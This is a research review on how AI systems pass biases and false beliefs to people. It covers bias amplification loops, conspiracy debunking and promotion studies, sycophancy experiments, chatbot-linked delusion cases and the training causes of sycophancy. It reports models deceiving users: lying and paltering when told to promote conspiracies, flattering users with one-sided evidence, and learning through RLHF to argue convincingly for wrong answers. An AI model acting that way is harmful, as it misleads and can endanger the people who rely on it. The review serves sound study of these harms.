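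Much of this gap may come from models being more consistent than individual people. If 101 people each independently chose the expected face 63% of the time, a majority vote would choose it over 99% of the time. The models could have learned the majority impression without the individual variation. The gap still matters for someone who asks a model whom to hire, because the model turns a vague impression that people might disagree about into a near-certain preference. When Lehr and colleagues asked about decisions such as choosing a university president, GPT-5 recommended the more competent-looking person 97% of the time.

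### The network's answers and the label "AI"

Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied 100 of the original participants' answers and then judged ten new sets themselves. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the original 53%. In a supplementary experiment, the network exaggerated the bias more than people did, even when both had learned from the same examples.

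New participants then saw either the network's answers or these people's answers. In two of the four groups, the experimenters lied about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed their answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
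| People | Another person | 0.9 points | 11% |

The label mainly affected whether people changed an answer on the spot. They switched to an answer labelled as AI about a third of the time, even when it came from people. How much bias they learned depended more clearly on the actual source, probably because the network's answers were more biased and more consistent. The label's effect on learned bias appeared only gradually over the trials.

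### Accurate advice and biased advice

Glickman and Sharot tested whether advice can also improve people's unaided judgement. They had 120 people estimate the percentage of moving dots travelling from left to right. After each estimate, participants decided how much weight to give an "AI" answer before seeing it. The answers came from three simple programs. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made random errors that were just as large on average.

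| | Average bias toward "right" | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| With the accurate program | 1.3 points | 13.5 points |
| With the biased program | 2.7 points | 14.7 points |
| With the randomly wrong program | 1.2 points | 14.4 points |

The accurate program made people's own estimates more accurate. The biased one made their estimates lean to the right, but people's errors were no larger on average than when they worked alone, so by that measure the bias did not compound. However, everyone worked alone first, so practice may have hidden some harm. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the biased program shifted estimates by about 5 points, and the accurate one reduced the average error by 3.6 points.

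The accurate and biased programs influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers requested photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, only about 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

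This experiment is closer to everyday use than the one with dots, but participants answered soon after seeing pictures labelled as financial managers, and Glickman and Sharot don't establish how long the effect lasts. The control group also can't show whether generated images influence people more than an equally skewed set of ordinary photographs would.

### Errors that remain after the system is gone

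In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI system gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, in which the cells were split 60 to 40. People rarely got these samples wrong without advice. Vicente and Matute switched the system off partway through the task.

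In 2026, the same two psychologists repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where some participants first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the samples the system got wrong.

| Experiment | Order of the two phases | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
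| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third experiment | With AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | With AI and a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the system kept making the same mistake it made after it was switched off. Participants who practised alone first made as many errors as the others once the advice began, so practice didn't protect them. Noticing the system's mistakes wasn't enough to protect people either, since about 81% of participants in the third experiment of 2023 said they had detected errors in the advice.

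The mistake also affected how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In that experiment, people who had already used the system put 3.7 out of five such samples in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet. This suggests that people who used the system had learned a slightly different rule. If they had only become careless, their answers to these samples should have favoured neither category.

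Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the second phase came straight after the first. Their participants also started with almost no bias, so the system created an error, as the dengue tool did, instead of worsening an existing one.

### Attempts to repeat the result

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of Glickman and Sharot's full chain. The closest test is *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose two character traits for each, first alone and then with recommendations. The measure of gender stereotyping was based on earlier ratings of how strongly each trait is associated with men or women.

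Stereotypical recommendations made people's choices more stereotyped than when they chose alone. Recommendations that went against the stereotype reversed the bias, but had less influence. Both effects appeared again in a second experiment with 191 people on a different recruitment platform. Both also appeared when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each person, so text from a language model can strengthen or weaken a bias that people already have.

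But Allan and colleagues chose the traits that GPT-3.5 had to include, so they didn't test the model's own bias. They also measured people's choices while the advice was on the screen, so those choices may show people following it. Glickman and Sharot instead measured answers that people gave before seeing the advice.

### Retraining on the results

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of the people whom the first had influenced. Their experiment therefore went from people to a network and back to people only once, and the loop in their title is an extrapolation. The argument by Marin-Llobet and colleagues about successive generations of models has the same gap.

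Later studies have tested parts of this step in language models. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new versions, either by continuing the opening words of real biographies or by imitating a few complete examples. The researchers trained on these new versions and repeated the process for five rounds. In some runs they kept training the same model, and in others they trained a fresh copy each round.

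The scores below reflect how much the model's success at identifying a person's profession differed between men and women. Higher scores mean larger differences.

| Training | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continued openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, imitated examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Fresh copy, continued openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
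| Fresh copy, imitated examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Bias rose in the first round under every method, before the model's general knowledge had declined much. After that, the pattern is less consistent than Proskurina and colleagues suggest. In the second row, bias fell almost back to its starting level, perhaps because the model was failing generally. By then its score on a broad multiple-choice test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give. With a fresh copy and continued openings, most of the increase came in the first round.

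The model was also tiny by current standards, and the researchers didn't filter its text or add new human biographies between rounds. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human text prevented or reduced the general decline in quality. But mixing in real data may not remove bias. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures of real and model-written data and found that inherited bias harmed performance on tasks directly related to it. None of their three remedies worked for every task and type of bias.

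These studies retrain models without people in between. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes both people and an AI in a mathematical model. Each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity with some random error. An AI adviser combines all the users' beliefs and announces the result. Users then combine the announcement with their own measurements, without realising that it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. In the next round, the adviser learns from these inflated beliefs.

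The outcome depends on *n*λ₁λ₂, where *n* is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the adviser. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence multiplies with every round while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence, so the group never corrects its early errors. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction puts the product above 1.

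This explains how a group could get stuck on a wrong answer, but not how a shared bias would grow. The measurement errors in the model are random, so the group is as likely to settle on a number that is too high as too low. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust in each person's opinion tends to fall as a group gets larger, which would keep the product down.

The researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. After some new versions came out, the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, but in other cases it grew. A new version can also change who uses a chatbot and for what, so the drops are weak evidence that models were reinforcing their users' beliefs.

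Including people may even slow such changes. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. In another experiment, opinions in mixed groups seemed to become less polarised, though the evidence is preliminary. Neither experiment measured accuracy, and a group's opinions can vary and still all be wrong in the same direction.

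## Conversations about false beliefs

In the experiments with faces and tissue samples, people started with almost no bias and picked up an error from an AI system. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked already holds the false belief before the conversation starts. An assistant might talk them out of it or give them new arguments for it. Researchers have observed both, though usually after telling the assistant which side to take.

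### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it at 50 or above then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. A randomly chosen group discussed an unrelated topic. For the others, the model received their rating and reasons, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported.

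In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory with the model and by 1% among the rest, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. This is offsetting, because the people who discussed their theory ended up less wrong than those who didn't. But most of them still leaned toward the theory. Only 27% of those in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale.

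The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect was only 5.8 points for people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and the true figure for them could be close to zero.

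The model achieved this almost entirely with true claims. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code added spurious rows to the public data. In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may change slightly.

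Other experiments make it unlikely that the main result came from those mistakes. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan reproduced the result with students in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found reduced belief among 1,224 people who talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored that study, so the Dartmouth experiments are the more independent check.

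### Which part of the conversation works

*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The conversation still reduced belief when participants knew that GPT-4 was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it gave them information without otherwise trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared only when GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting evidence against the theory.

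In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human. So people don't seem to change their minds just because the evidence comes from a machine.

It is less clear how closely the evidence has to match a person's own reasons. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation about the participant's specific claim reduced confidence in it more than a statement that the claim was wrong did. But that statement contained no evidence, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of evidence from the benefit of tailoring it. A standard essay with good evidence would have been a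 better comparison.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to argue against a belief that was probably false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, and told a model to argue for or against it. The table shows average changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The models had permission to lie except in the third row.

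| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it instead. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

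Some results suggested that the truth had an advantage. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard arguments for it. A second conversation, in which another copy of the model corrected the false claims, also lowered belief to below its starting level. But people heard the correction immediately, along with an admission that the AI had misled them, and someone who hears a false argument outside an experiment may never hear a correction.

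People didn't notice much wrong with the misleading conversations. They rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and about equally unbiased.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%. It refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it complied, it still had 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, someone could argue that a government agency was behind an attack by listing real occasions when the agency lied, while leaving out the evidence about who carried out the attack.

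False claims don't explain why the newer models were persuasive either. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories more than Gemini 3 Pro did, partly because it complied with the instruction more often. Yet 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

These experiments show what a model can do when someone tells it to mislead. Ordinary users rarely want that, but they often describe a situation from their own side and ask for an opinion.

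### Who was right in an argument

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied such conversations in two stages. They first gave 11 models thousands of descriptions of users' past or planned actions. On average, the models approved of the actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases from an online forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Choosing cases this way sets the human figure at 0%, so any difference of opinion would count against the models, but it is hard to explain half of the verdicts that way.

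In three experiments, 2,405 people read or discussed either an agreeable response to a conflict or one that challenged them. In two of these, they imagined being the person whom forum readers had blamed. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. The table compares people who got the agreeable response with people who got the challenging one. Both ratings used seven-point scales.

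| | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varying tone | 804 | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
| Their own conflict | 800 | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Neither a warmer tone nor the label changed these effects, so agreement seems to have mattered more than friendliness. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, notes that the agreeable chatbots rarely mentioned the other person's perspective. This omission may have caused part of the harm, as it does when a model palters (misleads with true statements).

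The results are strong evidence that agreeable and challenging chatbots lead people to different conclusions, but weaker evidence of compounding, because no participants thought about their conflict without a chatbot. The agreeable chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, the challenging one may have made them more humble, or both. Batista and Griffiths' number experiment had the same gap. In the live chats, the researchers also couldn't know who had been in the wrong. If a participant had been treated badly, the challenging chatbot might have persuaded them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

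In an earlier preprint of the paper, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the agreeable version's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train models on users' approval therefore have a reason to keep them agreeable.

### More extreme and more certain

Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred to talk to the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they saw the disagreeable one as highly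 biased.

A more extreme opinion isn't necessarily less accurate, and many political questions have no agreed answer to check it against. The increase in certainty is more worrying, because an agreeable chatbot shows people facts that support their views, and its users seem to have treated those facts as a fair sample of the evidence.

Rathje and colleagues attributed the changes in attitude to this one-sided choice of facts. Validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations, but not why their views became more extreme. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a later experiment, found that slanted search results strongly affected people's views of ranked-choice voting, while a flattering tone had a smaller effect. Batista and Griffiths likewise found that the choice of examples did more harm than praise did. An assistant that stopped complimenting its users would therefore still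 be a problem if it kept selecting evidence to suit them.

In practice, the selection may not be one-sided enough to cause harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. According to the abstract, which Human Progress reproduces, the AI's advice flattered people and mostly gave reasons for the choice they already leaned toward. Yet on average, it moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted otherwise.

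One possible explanation is that people already knew the arguments for their own side. Suppose someone leans toward buying a house and can think of four reasons to buy and none to wait. If an assistant lists those four reasons and adds two for waiting, its answer favors the user's side, but the user learns only the two reasons for waiting. The chatbots in the experiments by Cheng and Rathje took one side throughout, so users were less likely to hear anything new against their own position.

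### Whether people listen to a chatbot that disagrees

In one set of experiments, people dismissed a disagreeable chatbot as biased, but it still reduced their certainty. This is compatible with another set, in which conspiracy believers changed their minds, because people can learn something from a source they consider biased.

Differences in design may explain the rest. Conspiracy believers chose the topic and explained their reasons, so the model could address the evidence they relied on. Rathje and colleagues tested four set topics, on which a participant might have had no particular evidence in mind. Conspiracy theories also make claims about what happened, such as that explosives brought down a building, and a chatbot can check these against records. Political opinions depend partly on values, so someone who hears only the opposing case has more reason to suspect bias. The undecided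 people in the 2026 conspiracy study thought the chatbot was about equally unbiased whichever side it took, perhaps because they had less at stake.

The instructions matter too, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to persuade participants. Participants also couldn't switch to a chatbot that agreed with them. People at home can, and the preferences that Cheng and Rathje measured suggest that many would. The conspiracy experiments therefore show that an assistant can correct a false belief, but not that believers would seek out such a conversation or stay in it.

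### How a careful reasoner is misled

Most people in these experiments had one short conversation. The 100-round simulations by Chandra and colleagues, described earlier, show what could happen in much longer ones. A short calculation with their numbers shows how a chatbot can mislead a perfect reasoner while reporting only true evidence.

In each round, the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, and each points to the truth 60% of the time. After each report, a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The user starts at even odds and becomes 99% sure of an answer when reports in its favour outnumber the others by 12, which brings the odds to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

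Now suppose that the chatbot always reports whichever true piece of evidence suits the user's stated opinion.

- If the user states the false answer, the chatbot can support it unless both pieces point to the truth. The chance of a misleading report is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.
- If the user states the true answer, a misleading report occurs only when both pieces are misleading. The chance is 0.4², or 16%.
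- An impartial chatbot would give a misleading report 40% of the time in either case.

Each simulated user states each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If *q* is the probability that a user gives to the false answer, the chance that the next report misleads them is 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*), which is above one half when *q* is above about 71%. An undecided user who happens to get three more misleading reports than accurate ones reaches 77%, so their next report is more likely to be misleading than accurate. If the conversation could go on forever, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the false answer, compared with fewer than 1% of users with an impartial chatbot.

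The chatbot in this example supports whichever answer the user states, whether true or false. The danger comes from the feedback between what the user says and what the chatbot selects. In a further simulation, Chandra and colleagues had a chatbot invent evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Unsuspecting users became falsely certain less often with this chatbot than with a sycophantic one that made things up.

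### What the simulated user knows

The calculation assumes that the user doesn't know the chatbot selects its evidence. The suspicious users in Chandra and colleagues' other simulations knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot would choose each reply, and only had to work out how often it chose replies that way. Real people know far less about the assistants they use. Someone who has been warned in general terms that chatbots flatter their users still doesn't know which facts a chatbot has left out.

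In other respects, the simulated users are worse off than real ones, because they can't look anything up, ask a friend or end the conversation. The simulations show that good reasoning alone doesn't fully protect users from false beliefs, but we can't use them to estimate how many real users will form such beliefs.

That also depends on how often real chatbots give in. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. But *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models affirmed repeated false statements, such as that a square has five sides, in only 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. Models may resist plainly false claims and still go along with a user who has an unusual theory of physics or a one-sided account of a quarrel, so no single figure for sycophancy can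 cover all these cases.

### Reports of delusions

Since 2025, journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues retell the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected the chatbot was flattering them, but they didn't immediately stop believing what they had come to believe.

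By late 2025, the Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases. News reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

Researchers have suggested several ways a chatbot could contribute to false beliefs. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, feeling understood may strengthen a person's trust in a chatbot whatever the subject of the conversation. The review also points out that people use "sycophancy" for several things, including agreeing with a belief, adding detail to it and mirroring the user's emotions. These could have different effects. For example, someone who suspects that their neighbours are watching them might find simple agreement comforting, but a chatbot that suggests how the neighbours do it gives them something new to believe.

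The philosopher Lucy Osler takes this idea further by arguing that people can come to "hallucinate with AI", as *When the market asks no price* summarises. Her argument draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools and people someone thinks with. A person who relies on a notebook to remember appointments does part of their remembering on paper, so if the notebook contains a mistake, their memory is wrong too. A chatbot can also respond to a belief and add to it. On Osler's account, it may help to sustain a distorted belief without the correction that another person would usually provide.

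The argument is useful because it covers the whole exchange, not only whether the chatbot made a false statement. A delusion could grow through a hundred replies that each accept the previous message and add a little. The argument offers a way to describe such cases but no evidence of how often they happen. People don't always correct each other either. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who flatter powerful bosses and teenage friends who reinforce each other's worries. The main difference may be that a chatbot is available at any hour and never gets tired of the subject.

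### What the cases can't show

A case report can establish that a person talked to a chatbot and that their beliefs changed, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone may start talking to a chatbot for hours because they are already developing a psychotic illness. Drugs, lack of sleep and isolation can also contribute to the change, and ketamine can distort a person's sense of reality on its own. The chatbot could still have made things worse, but it would be hard to determine by how much.

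The same difficulty affects larger studies of heavy use. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The commentary also discusses reports of teenagers who died by suicide after long engagement with chatbots, and concludes that the chatbots' contribution remains uncertain.

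Collections of cases can't show how common the problem is either. Suppose one adult in 10,000 develops a delusion for the first time each year, whatever technology they use. Among 500 million chatbot users, that would be 50,000 people a year, and many of them would probably mention their new beliefs to a chatbot. Three hundred cases could then all be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of the real harm, since most people who become deluded don't contact a journalist or a campaign group.

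To find out whether agreeable chatbots contribute to delusions, researchers would need to compare how common delusions are among people who use them and otherwise similar people who don't. They can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they could randomly assign volunteers to more or less agreeable assistants for several months and watch for early signs such as growing certainty and withdrawal from friends. Hopkins and colleagues also want developers to monitor harm after a model's release and publish the results, as drug companies must for medicines.

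## Why people and models make some of the same errors

A chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief makes the same error as the user, but it has none of the hopes or fears that can make a belief attractive to a person. The cause must lie in how developers built it. Researchers have proposed four kinds of cause. Models may copy biases from human writing or learn them from raters who liked biased answers. People and models may also work under similar constraints, or the biased answer may be a good guess given the examples each has had to learn from. Several of these causes could contribute to a single bias. Telling them apart matters because only some of them should weaken as training improves.

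### Biases copied from human writing

A model can learn people's common mistakes by predicting the text they write. Anchoring could be one of them, if writers who have just mentioned a number tend to choose a budget close to it. If so, the bias should come from the first stage of training, before developers turn the model into an assistant.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example instructions and answers that developers had used to turn them into assistants. They trained each model on each set three times and scored the resulting 12 assistants on 32 biases. If the examples cause the biases, assistants trained on the same examples should have similar scores, but if the earlier stage of training causes them, the similarity should be between assistants built on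 the same model.

| Assistants grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 12% |
| Example collection | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

The original model mattered more than the examples, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. But the groups overlapped a lot. Grouping by original model scored only 0.104 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect.

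Fine-tuning also mattered. Before it, both models scored close to zero on belief bias for valid arguments (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the fine-tuned models kept the direction of bias typical of their original model, even when they had learned from the other model's examples. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning brings it out. The untuned models may also have answered too erratically for any bias to show.

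OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also have different architectures. Either difference could explain why their biases differ, so the experiment can't show that biased writing was responsible. A better test would be to train one architecture on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

Copying also does not easily explain biases that models reverse, if those reversals are real. It can explain a bias that is stronger in models than in people only if we add an assumption, such as that models always give the majority's answer. The best models still learn from human writing, yet they no longer give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. One reason may be that people have written a great deal about why that answer is wrong.

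### Answers that raters liked

Sycophancy is the bias that learning from approval seems most likely to cause. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

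To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

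When tested on 266 common misconceptions, the model that scored answers during the training of Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the corrections had no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar scoring model. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers still scored higher 45% of the time.

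Newer data suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of human ratings. In two of them, raters chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. In the third, Community Alignment, which used raters from five countries, the figure was 52%. Some of this preference was justified, because the user was right.

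The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. So whether ratings teach a model to flatter people seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

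### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

Even a weak preference can have a large effect if training keeps rewarding it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how, using an idealised version of the training in which each possible answer has a score *r*. Training multiplies the answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

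Suppose every answer that agrees with the user's mistake scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(β*d*). If β*d* is 1.1, the odds triple:

- A model that agreed 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3) will agree 50% of the time.
- A model that agreed 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99) will agree about 3% of the time.

The same reward therefore has much more effect on questions where the model was already unsure. If *d* is negative, training makes the model less sycophantic.

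Shapira and colleagues tested how often scoring models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then had publicly available scoring models rate them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

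They also suggest that human bias may pass directly to models, because people who rate answers to their own questions may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. They haven't tested this. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits the idea, since its users judge answers to their own questions, but the collections differ in many other ways.

Approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before the training on scores began, so earlier stages must have contributed. Replacing human raters with an automated judge may not remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly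 chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Information in a conversation can make models more likely to agree with users when they shouldn't, even without further training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised this inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Approval could also teach a model to make its mistakes convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People who had three minutes to judge each answer accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. With a different scoring model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but it had learned to select or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments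 for false answers. In a programming task, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points.

This became a standard example of training that accidentally teaches a model to mislead people, but the set-up had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The scoring model didn't see the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

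Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the test with human judges. They also report that the original team defended the missing information as realistic, because raters often can't read everything. That is true of some questions. The experiment is good evidence about training in which nobody can check the answer, but not about training in general.

Raters' approval explains sycophancy better than it explains anchoring. Raters have no obvious reason to reward a budget for being close to an irrelevant number, unless the number influenced them too.

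### Limits that people and models share

A third explanation is that any system with limited memory, or one that takes in information in sequence, will take similar shortcuts. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, offer what they describe as a mathematical proof of this for some biases. It concerns attention, the mechanism through which earlier words in a text affect how a language model processes later ones. They assume that:

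1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one earlier word has some weight at a later position.
2. No word can draw on words that come after it. This is called causal masking.
3. The output depends on both the words and their positions.

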